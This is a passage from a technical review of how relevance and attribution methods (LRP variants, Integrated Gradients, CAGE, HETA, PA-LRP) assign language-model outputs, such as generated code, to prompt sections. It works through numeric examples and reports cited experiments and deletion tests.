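| Magnitudes, no normalisation, section sum | 3.1 | 7.9 | B |
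| Signed scores, no normalisation, section sum | 3.1 | 1.3 | A |

### Which output tokens count

Huang and colleagues average over the code and ignore any other text in the answer. This suits questions about the whole program, but it can give a low score to a section that matters for only one line. In the `unique_words` example, suppose the requirement receives 60 percent of the prompt's relevance for the five tokens of `word.lower()` and 5 percent for the other 55 tokens of the program. Its average share over the whole program is then below 10 percent, while a programmer who selects only those five tokens sees 60 percent.

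In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain different output tokens for different purposes. To check whether their method finds the relevant statements in a variable-tracking task, they explain only the answer tokens. For deletion tests, they explain the full response, including the model's reasoning and the end-of-text token.

### Signs or magnitudes

With signed scores, B ranks below A because its 3 and −3 cancel, as do its 0.3 and −0.3. With magnitudes, those entries count towards B's score.

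Predicting the effect of deleting B requires the signs. On the simplest reading, deleting all three tokens should lower the logit of `main` by $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$. The sum of the magnitudes, 7, doesn't predict any particular change. It measures how much the section contributed to the computation in either direction, so a section whose tokens have opposing effects scores high even if its net effect is small. Summing magnitudes also accumulates noise. If each of 200 tokens had a random error of plus or minus 0.5, the errors would largely cancel in a signed sum, but their magnitudes would add up to 100.

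Liang and colleagues keep the signs. Their method replaces chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text token, leaves the response $y$ as it is, and measures the change in the response's log probability:

$$\Delta F = \sum_t \Big[ \log p(y_t \mid x_1, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

where $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ is the masked one and $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix. The token scores add up to $\Delta F$, so a sum over a sentence or a passage is in the same units as the measured change. Even so, Liang and colleagues set negative scores to zero for one of their two deletion metrics, and they add up only the positive scores when they rank sentences as evidence.

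One reason to count negative scores as influence is that, as *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out, a token with negative attribution may belong to a wrong turn that the model had to take before it found the right solution. The paper's method therefore reports two numbers for each segment, the strength of its attribution and how consistently its tokens' scores share a sign. A simple version of the second number is the size of the signed sum divided by the sum of magnitudes. This ratio is 1 for A and $1.3 / 7.9$, or about 0.16, for B, which would show a reader that B's high magnitude comes from scores that largely cancel.

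### Per-output normalisation

Without normalisation, the result depends almost entirely on `main`, because the prompt received ten times as much relevance for it as for `()`. A scores higher on `main`, with 3 against B's average magnitude of 2.33, but lower on `()`, with 0.1 against 0.3. Normalisation gives the two output tokens equal weight, so B's lead on `()` outweighs A's lead on `main`, which is smaller in relative terms.

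Huang and colleagues normalise LRP scores because the scores have no upper bound and a fair comparison needs a common scale. The scale of the raw scores depends on things that don't matter to a programmer, such as the size of the logit, and dividing by the sum removes their effect on the scale.

But the division also amplifies the scores for output tokens that hardly depend on the prompt. If $s_j$ is the prompt's total magnitude for output token $j$, the formula multiplies every score in that column by $1/s_j$. In the example, the factor is 0.1 for `main` and 1 for `()`. The factor is larger for the brackets because 9 of their 10 points of magnitude went to the prefix, leaving only 1 for the prompt. Even if the prompt's total for the brackets had been 0.001, their column would have counted as much as the one for `main`. Programs contain many closing brackets, indentation tokens and repeated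 variable names, and if the prompt's scores for these tokens are mostly numerical noise, that noise counts as much as the scores for any other token.

One remedy is to keep the generated prefix in the denominator. The prompt scores for `()` then shrink to a tenth of their previous size, so A again has the higher average, at 0.155 to B's 0.132. The division still cancels the factor that depends on the size of the logit. But the prefix grows with every token, and if its share of the relevance grows too, the section scores will mainly reflect the opening lines of the program.

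### Sum or mean over a section

B's magnitudes add up to 7.9 and A's to 3.1, but B has three tokens and A has only one. Huang and colleagues take the mean, which describes a typical token of the section, so that differences in section length don't decide the outcome. The sum describes the section as a whole, and with per-output normalisation it can be read as the section's share of the prompt's relevance magnitude, here 20 percent for A and 80 percent for B.

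The mean also depends on how wordy a section is. The requirement in the `unique_words` prompt has eight words, and adding eight polite words with no relevance would halve its mean without changing its total relevance. This is appropriate for pruning, where the aim is to cut padding, but misleading for deciding which section to edit, since a long section with a low mean may still account for most of the relevance.

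To get sentence scores from token scores, Walker and Ewetz average the table entries that pair a token in one sentence with a token in another, whereas Liang and colleagues add up the token scores. A long sentence can therefore rank high by one method and low by the other on the same token scores.

Means from different prompts are not directly comparable either. The normalised scores of all $N$ prompt tokens add up to 1, so the average token scores $1/N$, which is 0.002 in a 500-token prompt and 0.001 in a 1,000-token prompt. Huang and colleagues' prompts vary in length as new programs are added, so a plain average over them gives more weight to the short ones. Multiplying each score by $N$ would correct this and give the average token a score of 1.

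### The Attribution Contract

So far the generated prefix has either dropped out of the calculation or appeared in a denominator. Whether it should receive relevance at all depends on the question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

- the model score to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log probability;
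- the conditioning, meaning what stays fixed during the attribution;
- the output to explain, such as one token, a span or the whole answer;
- the generative process, for example writing from left to right;
- the eligible features, meaning the inputs that may receive attribution.

An input that is held fixed keeps its actual value in the forward pass, so it still affects the prediction, but the method does not vary it and gives it no score. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive a score, "Le chien est" gets much of the attribution for "noir", because those words help to predict it. If only the prompt tokens can receive scores, the attribution concentrates on "black".

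For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three common contracts:

| Contract | Score | Stays fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log probability of one token | Nothing | Prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log probability of one token | Generated prefix | Prompt |
| Span-level prompt | Log probability of a whole span | The generated span | Prompt |

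Diffusion language models refine a whole text over several rounds, which raises further questions, such as which round determined the answer. Huang and colleagues' formula comes closest to the prompt-conditioned contract, repeated for each code token and averaged, but it uses the logit instead of the log probability.

A common misreading, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, is to treat a local next-token attribution as if it explained the role of the prompt. In Nguyen's example, a model summarises a document and adds a false fact. The heatmap for the false word is dark on the summary's preceding words and pale on the document. A reader can't conclude from this that the document had nothing to do with the error, because the heatmap shows which text helped to predict that word given the summary so far. In the `unique_words` program, the second `key`, in `if key not in seen:`, might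 draw nearly all its relevance from the line above, where the model introduced the name. The requirement could still have mattered, since the model may have written the line above because of it.

Removing the prefix from the results prevents this misreading but can cause another. Normalising over the prompt alone makes the prompt's shares add up to 100 percent for every output token, even tokens that depend almost entirely on the prefix.

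#### The experiments

Nguyen measured how much attribution the prefix receives when OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, answers 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from an all-zero baseline to the real embeddings, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the input.

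Under the local next-token contract, 29 percent of the absolute attribution went to tokens the model had generated, 25 percent to the question, and 10 percent to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). The remaining 36 percent went to the tokens of the chat template, much of it to the marker that opens the text. Someone who read the heatmap as an explanation of the prompt's role would therefore see only a quarter of the attribution on the question.

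Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and attributed the same outputs to the prompt alone. The ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably. Its rank correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.63, where 1 means an identical order, and the five highest-ranked tokens overlapped by 56 percent on average. So with Integrated Gradients, removing the prefix tokens from the earlier ranking does not give the same result as attributing to the prompt alone.

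With LRP, dropping the prefix scores leaves the prompt scores unchanged, at least for a single output token, because both come from the same backward pass. LRP therefore avoids one source of disagreement, but its rankings can still change when scores are averaged over several output tokens, as in the worked example.

The choice of model score mattered about as much. Nguyen explained the logit, the log probability and the probability of the same token and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens:

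| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Unlike its logit, a token's log probability depends on the competing tokens. Someone who checks code attributions that start from the logit against changes in probability may therefore blame the attribution method for a mismatch caused by the choice of score.

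#### Completeness against faithfulness

Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. Conservation plays a similar role in LRP. Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and this output difference, as a percentage of the difference. On 60 of the questions, the median error was 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200, so more steps did not reliably reduce the error.

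The cause was mostly the router, which picks different experts as the input moves from the baseline to the real text. These switches change the output abruptly, and the gradient doesn't capture them. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those picked for the real input, the median error fell steadily from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent with 200. The error also tended to fall with more steps in a diffusion model that fills in tokens in a fixed order, although the two models are very different.

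Despite their poor completeness, the scores were somewhat useful for ranking tokens. Nguyen removed the highest-scoring tokens first and compared the effect with that of removing tokens in random orders. The attribution did better than the random orders on 91 percent of the output tokens. In the reverse test, which restores tokens in order of their scores, it did better on 78 percent. The correlation between the completeness error and the advantage over a random order was only −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Scores can therefore fail the completeness test and still rank tokens better than chance, and the size of the completeness error is of little use for judging the ranking. However, beating a random order is a weak test, and the attribution failed it on 9 percent of the output tokens in the deletion test.

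Nguyen concludes from this that a test should change only the eligible features, not the fixed parts, and measure the same score that the attribution explains. For a span, that means recomputing the probability of the original text, because a test on newly generated text would measure something else.

All of these numbers come from applying Integrated Gradients to very short answers. The prefix of a 300-token program is far longer than the 16 tokens Nguyen allowed, and code often repeats its own names, so the 29 percent is not a reliable estimate of the split in a program.

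### Following influence through the generated code

The prefix also depends on the prompt. If the requirement led the model to write `key = word.lower()`, and that line led to `if key not in seen:`, the requirement indirectly influenced the later line. Scores for the prompt alone miss this indirect influence. The usual procedure, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, explains each output token, sets the scores of earlier generated tokens to zero and adds up the rest. The procedure of Huang and colleagues fits this description, apart from the normalisation.

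CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz propose, keeps the scores between generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each output token's scores by their sum, this time including the prefix. The results form a matrix $A$, in which each row holds the shares that earlier tokens have in one output token. CAGE then computes

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends after finitely many terms because no token can influence an earlier one. To explain a line of code, one adds up the rows of $Y$ for its tokens and reads off the columns that belong to the prompt.

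In the worked example, `main` has positive relevance of 3 from A and 4 from B, so their shares are 0.43 and 0.57. For `()`, the positive relevance adds up to 9.7. A directly receives $0.1/9.7$, or about 0.01, B receives 0.06 and `main` receives 0.93. CAGE passes the 0.93 on to the prompt in the proportions that held for `main`:

$$0.01 + 0.93 \times 0.43 \approx 0.41 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.06 + 0.93 \times 0.57 \approx 0.59 \quad \text{for B}$$

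The direct scores alone would have given A 10 percent of the prompt's magnitude for `()`. With the indirect route, it has 41 percent.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on facts, arithmetic and question answering, with five base methods and four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For the arithmetic problems, they inserted irrelevant sentences and counted how many relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE scored higher than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, with a perturbation method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score rose from 0.262 to 0.437. In deletion tests, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11 to 16 percent, although some margins were tiny.

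Removing the normalisation or the restriction to positive scores can make the values explode or flip sign as they pass along the chain. Walker and Ewetz report that either change consistently made the attributions worse, but their results are mixed. On Qwen 3 8B with the perturbation method, removing the normalisation raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.186 to 0.212. With a method that combines attention and gradients, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

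None of the base methods was a version of LRP. Applying CAGE to LRP would require no extra backward passes, but it would discard the negative relevances, so an example function that made the model's choice less likely would appear to have no influence.

Nguyen mentions CAGE together with HETA, the method that Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, developed for models that write from left to right. HETA follows influence through the layers of the model rather than from one generated token to the next. Its score for the influence of token $x_i$ on a target token $x_T$ is

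$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the target. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log probability, or how quickly its gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. It addresses a known weakness of gradients, which can be zero at a point even when a larger change in the input would alter the output. $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the method masks the token.

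Because HETA's score is a product, a token with a small $M_i$ scores low even if masking it changes the prediction a great deal. No score is negative, so HETA cannot show that a token counted against the output. In a test that perturbs the input according to the scores, HETA reached 10.3 on GPT-J, an older open model, and the next best method reached 2.05. The comparison included no version of LRP. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA needs more time and memory than other methods and becomes inefficient on long texts. For a target of several tokens, HETA adds up the separate scores, so it would still miss the requirement's indirect role in `if key not in seen:`.

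The evidence for tracing through generated text is strongest for long exchanges. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's output back through earlier turns, one at a time. On a benchmark of agent conversations, tracing with attention scores raised the share of true source turns found from 18 to 87 percent. With a scorer that only compared the texts' meanings, without looking inside the model, the share rose from 39.8 to 76.5 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from the tracing itself. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, following contributions from the image and the prompt through the intermediate reasoning.

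Tracing can also assign too much influence. CAGE credits section A with 41 percent of `()` because A contributed to `main`. But a call to `run` would need the same brackets, so rewriting A might change the name without affecting them. Multiplying the shares assumes that whatever produced a token also accounts for all of that token's later effects.

For a whole program, there is less need for tracing in the first place. By the chain rule of probability,

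$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so if a change to the prompt makes `main` less likely, the loss already appears in the term for `main`. Adding up the direct effects on every token gives the full effect on the log probability of the program, and tracing through `main` as well would count part of it again. Tracing becomes useful when a programmer asks about one late line and wants to include the reasons for the lines before it. The chain rule also shows what per-output normalisation gives up. The terms add up to the program's log probability only if each keeps its own size, and normalisation makes them all equal.

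## Theoretical evidence: what the propagation rules guarantee

No way of combining token scores can correct scores that are wrong to begin with. The mathematical argument for trusting LRP's scores does not imply that they predict how a model responds when its prompt changes. The argument is that LRP's rules conserve relevance and that Achtibat and colleagues derive the rules for attention from a general theory.

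### What a correct total shows

Conservation rules out scores that add up to 50 for a logit of 14, but it doesn't guarantee that the 14 points are divided correctly. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that many decompositions satisfy conservation, and add that a faithful one should also approximate the original function as closely as possible.

Conserving relevance doesn't ensure that the scores show how words combine to produce an effect. For example, suppose the words "upper-case" and "lower-case" in the `unique_words` prompt's requirement together raise the logit of `lower` by 3 points. In one model, either word alone produces the whole increase. In another, the increase occurs only if both words are present. A method that conserves relevance and treats the two words alike must give each word 1.5 points in both models.

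| Model | Score of each word | Drop if one word is missing | Drop if both are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Both words are needed | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The scores predict the effect of removing both words but not the effect of removing one. So a prompt section's total can be right even when its token scores are wrong. However, conservation doesn't guarantee that the 3 points go to the requirement rather than the example function.

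In AttnLRP, bias terms also absorb some of the relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues concede that this technically violates conservation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules but describes relevance as "neither created nor destroyed" on its way to the input. Per-output normalisation also hides the loss, because the normalised scores always add up to 1.

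### What the derivation shows

The theory behind AttnLRP's rules is Deep Taylor Decomposition, which applies a Taylor expansion to each layer in turn. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined it for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is linear within small regions of its input space, but its slopes can change abruptly between regions. An expansion is therefore valid only if its reference point lies in the same region as the input. In a small trained network, Sixt and Landgraf found that a substantial number of reference points lay outside the input's region.

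They also proved two results about the choice of reference points in Deep Taylor Decomposition. If the points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the relevances have much the same form as input times gradient. If the points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. Four stated properties uniquely determine Shapley values, but no such set of properties exists for Deep Taylor Decomposition.

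The proofs cover ReLU networks, so they don't apply directly to a transformer with softmax and normalisation layers. But AttnLRP also allows a choice of reference points, and it uses different ones for the softmax and for the normalisation layers, so only tests can show whether the resulting rules work.

Sixt and Landgraf also describe an earlier finding that makes such tests seem more urgent. Under certain LRP rules, the heatmap stayed the same even after researchers randomised the parameters of the network's last layer. This happened because those rules multiply matrices with only positive entries, and the product soon loses almost all information about the later layers. The epsilon rule keeps negative weights, so this explanation does not apply to it.

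### One function, two explanations

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct objection, using the function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. A network can compute $x_1 x_2$ first and multiply the result by $x_3$, or compute $x_2 x_3$ first and multiply that by $x_1$.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. In the first network, $x_3$ and the intermediate result $x_1 x_2$ each receive 12, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ then receive 6 each from the intermediate result. In the second network, $x_1$ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. Achtibat and colleagues also have a rule for multiplying several factors in one step, which would assign 8 to each input.

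| Calculation | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, for any order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Setting any one of the three inputs to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, regardless of which product the network computes first. The leave-one-out scores therefore add up to 72, so no method that conserves the output of 24 can match their size. Such a method could still reproduce their pattern by giving the three inputs equal scores, but AttnLRP does this only when it handles the whole product in one step.

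The example violates implementation invariance, an axiom requiring that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Earlier work had shown that LRP also violates it when a network's ReLU operations are rearranged, and in networks with batch normalisation, a layer common in image networks. Researchers solved the batch normalisation problem by merging that layer into the one before it. You et al. suggest that treating a larger part of the attention block as one unit might help in transformers, but they have not developed such a method.

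#### Does it matter for a fixed model?

A deployed model performs its calculations in a fixed order, so explaining the same output twice with the same software gives the same scores. In standard attention, the softmax between the two matrix products also prevents regrouping them.

Other parts of a transformer can be written in more than one way. For example, the gate in the feed-forward block is $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) \cdot b$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a \cdot \sigma(a)$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the software treats SiLU as an activation, $a$ and $b$ each receive half of the relevance. If it computes $a \cdot (\sigma(a) \cdot b)$ instead, $a$ receives half directly and another quarter through $\sigma(a)$, which leaves a quarter for $b$. The model writes the same program either way, so two attribution libraries could produce different attributions for it. Differences between the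 heatmaps of two models may also partly reflect how their developers wrote the formulas.

A more basic problem affects even a single model. If faithfulness means predicting how the output depends on the input, the correct answer depends only on the function. Two sets of scores that make different predictions for the same function cannot both be right, and the rules provide no way to tell which set, if either, is right. The axiom matters less to someone who wants to know how a network reached its output, because two networks may reach the same output in different ways. But a programmer deciding which part of a prompt to edit needs to know what effect the edit will have.

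### Testing LRP against leave-one-out

You et al. first tested the effect of multiplication order on real data. They built two small image classifiers with linear attention, which has no softmax, so one could compute $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. The classifiers had the same weights and therefore computed the same function. Both classified about 85 percent of handwritten digits correctly from 14-by-14-pixel images. For the leave-one-out scores, the researchers set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class.

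AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated with each other at 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical scores, as its definition requires, but these correlated with leave-one-out scores at −0.37. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still fail to predict the effect of removing a pixel.

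The second experiment used two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one on single sentences from the SST dataset and the other on full reviews from IMDB. You and colleagues hid one token at a time with the attention mask, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and averaged the correlations over all examples. They also ran a deletion test, masking text from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up. A larger gap between the two resulting curves is a better result.

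| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Both versions of LRP, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, agreed with leave-one-out more closely than Attention Rollout did. CP-LRP did much better than AttnLRP on single sentences, but the two were nearly equal on full reviews.

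To locate the difference, You et al. started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, in only some of the layers. On SST, doing this in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve layers, while doing it in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly, because the correlation stayed between 0.20 and 0.30 in every variant, and changing only the last two layers lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20.

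#### Is the softmax to blame?

Switching to CP-LRP stops relevance from passing through the softmax and also gives the values all the relevance of the attention product, where AttnLRP gives them half. You et al. note that the gap between the methods reflects both changes, so the experiment can't show how much of it is due to the softmax.

One suggested problem with the softmax rule is that identical scores produce identical attention weights by default, so LRP might spread relevance evenly over tokens that have no influence. This concern applies more to older rules than to AttnLRP, whose rule multiplies by the score itself. Scores of zero therefore receive no relevance, and if all the scores are equal, their relevances add up to zero.

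The other suggestion is more convincing. The rule relies on slopes, which describe small changes, whereas removing a token is a large change. If two scores are both 10, each attention weight is 0.5, and the slope of each weight with respect to its own score is 0.25. If one score fell from 10 to 0, the slope would predict a drop of 2.5 in its weight, which can fall by at most 0.5. AttnLRP multiplies the same slope by the same score. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the two scores receive relevances of 5 and −5.

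### How good a standard is leave-one-out?

Leave-one-out also has a weakness when tokens are redundant. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Reviews often repeat their verdict in different words, and You et al. suspect that such correlated features explain the small difference between the methods on IMDB.

Their deletion test supports the same conclusion. On IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out scores was less than half the gap for either version of LRP. This may be partly because the test masked 16 tokens at a time, while the leave-one-out scores came from masking one at a time. On SST, where the test also masked one token at a time, leave-one-out, CP-LRP and AttnLRP all had gaps between 0.78 and 0.83. Very different scores can evidently do about equally well in a deletion test, so a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out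 does not by itself make AttnLRP unfaithful.

Still, for a programmer who plans to delete a single word, leave-one-out measures the effect of exactly that edit, so an attribution that disagrees with it is wrong about that effect. The main reservation, which You and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may react to a masked token partly because such inputs are unusual. They also cite a theoretical result that scoring each input separately cannot faithfully explain certain functions of correlated inputs, which require scores for groups of inputs. Prompt sections are such groups, but adding up the separate scores of a section's tokens is not the same as measuring the section as a unit.

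Achtibat and colleagues send relevance through the softmax partly because one can then trace it into the layers that produce the queries and keys. AttnLRP also outperformed CP-LRP in their deletion tests on Llama 2-7B, a model much closer to today's code models than BERT is. Such comparisons need some caution. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations of LRP for transformers used its rules only in the attention blocks and not in the feed-forward blocks, so a gap between two methods can come from a part of the network unrelated to attention.

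Researchers still differ on which attention rule to use. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of models for cell biology, uses the CP-LRP rule for a model built on Gemma 2 but not for one built on Pythia. For code, it is sensible to run both AttnLRP and CP-LRP on the same prompt and program. If the example function ranks first under AttnLRP but the task description ranks first under CP-LRP, the ranking depends on the choice of rule as much as on the model.

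### Relevance that belongs to positions

A transformer's attention mechanism does not by itself supply the order of the tokens, so the model needs a positional encoding. Some models add a vector for each position to the token's embedding. Others, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of LRP give these positional encodings no relevance.

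When a position encoding is added to a token embedding at the input, the epsilon rule splits the relevance between them in proportion to their values. For an embedding entry of 3 and a position entry of 1, the token gets three quarters of the relevance and its position gets one quarter. Software that reports only the token's share discards the rest, so the reported scores no longer add up to the total relevance. Bakish and colleagues found that positions held 16.75, 22.39 and 9.22 percent of the relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer.

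With rotary encoding, no relevance is lost in this way, because the standard rules treat the rotation as a constant and pass all the relevance on to the queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues argue that the scores are still unfaithful, and they construct a tiny model to prove it. The model takes two tokens and has no softmax, and its attention depends only on the distance between the tokens. Every weight applied to the tokens' content is zero, so the output depends only on the positions and a constant. Standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero.

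This proves that the explanation is incomplete, since the heatmap does not show that the order of the two tokens mattered. Zero is still the correct score for their content, because replacing either token with another would not change the output.

#### The repair and its results

The method that Bakish and colleagues propose, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its positions, with a separate positional entry for every layer. At each layer with rotary encoding, half of the relevance that reaches a rotated query or key goes to the position, and the other half continues to the token:

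$$R(P_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde K_i)$$

Here $P_{i,k}$ is the position of token $i$ at layer $k$, and $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ are its rotated query and key. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevances of its embedding and of its positions at all layers. Bakish and colleagues prove that the propagation conserves relevance, but the final step removes all negative values, so the published scores don't add up to the logit.

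The objection from the three-factor example also applies to the one-half share. Combining the two rotations into one that depends on the distance between the tokens would make an attention score a product of query, rotation and key. Splitting the relevance equally among these three factors in one step would then give position a third instead of a half.

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP by masking tokens in order of relevance. The table shows one of their measures, based on the mean squared error of the model's output, where lower is better. "Position only" ranks the tokens by positional relevance alone.

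| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Llama 2-7B with compressed weights, film reviews | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP improved on AttnLRP in every row, by 3 to 39 percent. The 51 percent gain that the paper claims for TinyLlama comes from the position-only variant. In a second task with the same model, PA-LRP was slightly worse than AttnLRP (4.082 against 4.030). On DeiT, PA-LRP was better by about 4 points on average when the least relevant parts of the image were removed first, but worse in half of the comparisons when the most relevant parts were removed first.

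These gains may not come from position itself. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate entries for each layer, PA-LRP fell below AttnLRP on three of the four measures for Llama 2-7B. Much of the improvement may therefore come from collecting positive relevance at every layer before later steps can cancel it.

#### Why position may matter for code

None of these tests involved programs, so the importance of position for code attributions is still an inference. In the `unique_words` program, `return result` must come after the loop. If it were indented to the level of the loop's body, the function would end after the first word. To place the line correctly, the model has to keep track of which block it is in, and the line's position relative to earlier lines may help. Relative position may also help the model match a closing bracket to its opening one or pass arguments in the right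 order.

Standard LRP can assign relevance to the tokens involved. Indentation consists of tokens with their own embeddings, and an opening bracket can receive relevance through its key. But the score doesn't separate the effect of the bracket's identity from the effect of its position. A programmer therefore can't tell from the scores for an example function's tokens whether to move the function above the task description.

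Position also complicates the tests. Deleting a prompt section moves all the text after it, so the output may change because of the missing words or the new positions. Hiding the tokens with the attention mask, as You and colleagues did, keeps the remaining tokens in place. A direct test for code would swap two prompt sections without changing their wording and measure how far the probability of the original program falls.

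## Deletion tests: removing prompt text and measuring the change

Researchers use deletion tests to check whether relevance scores predict a model's behaviour, because the propagation rules alone cannot show this. If the attribution is right, removing the top-ranked prompt text lowers the model's output score quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked text hardly changes it.

### Two curves and the area between them

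Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models in five steps:

1. Record the logit of the chosen output token for the full input.
2. Rank the input tokens by relevance.
3. Remove the highest-ranked token, record the new logit, and continue down the ranking until no tokens are left.
4. Go back to the full input and remove the tokens again, this time from the bottom of the ranking upwards.
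5. Average the logits from each run, which gives the area under its curve, and subtract the average for "most relevant first" from the average for "least relevant first".

To remove a token, they replaced its whole embedding with zeros. With $f(x^k)$ for the logit of the $k$-th of $N$ inputs in a run, the result is

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f\big(x^{k}_{\text{least first}}\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f\big(x^{k}_{\text{most first}}\big)$$

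and a larger gap is better. Say that the logit of `lower` is 14 and that four words of the prompt add 4, 2, 1 and 0 points to it. If an attribution ranks them correctly, removing the most relevant word first gives logits of 14, 10, 8, 7 and 7, with an average of 9.2. Removing the least relevant word first gives 14, 14, 13, 11 and 7, with an average of 11.8. The gap is 2.6. The reverse ranking would score −2.6, and random rankings average out at zero.

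This calculation uses only the order of the scores. An attribution that gave the four words 100, 3, 2 and 1 points would also have a gap of 2.6, although its first score is far too high.

Insertion tests start from an empty input and put tokens back. Restoring the least relevant tokens first produces the same inputs as removing the most relevant tokens first, in reverse order. If both tests blank out tokens in the same way, a full insertion test therefore adds no information to a full deletion test.

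Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020, are simpler measures. Let $r$ be the top-ranked part of the input $x$, and let $x \setminus r$ be the rest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted token's probability falls when the text ranked most important is removed. It should be high, because the prediction should depend on that text. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only that text is kept, and it should be low because the text should be enough to support the prediction. For example, suppose the model gives `lower` a probability of 0.84 and the attribution ranks the requirement as most important for that token. If removing the requirement reduces the probability to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.44. If keeping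 only the requirement reduces it to 0.80, sufficiency is 0.04.

For many tokens of a program, both measures would be close to zero regardless of the attribution, because the generated prefix stays in place and is usually enough to predict a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name. A deletion test can therefore distinguish good rankings from bad ones only on tokens that depend on the prompt.

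### AttnLRP's results in 2024

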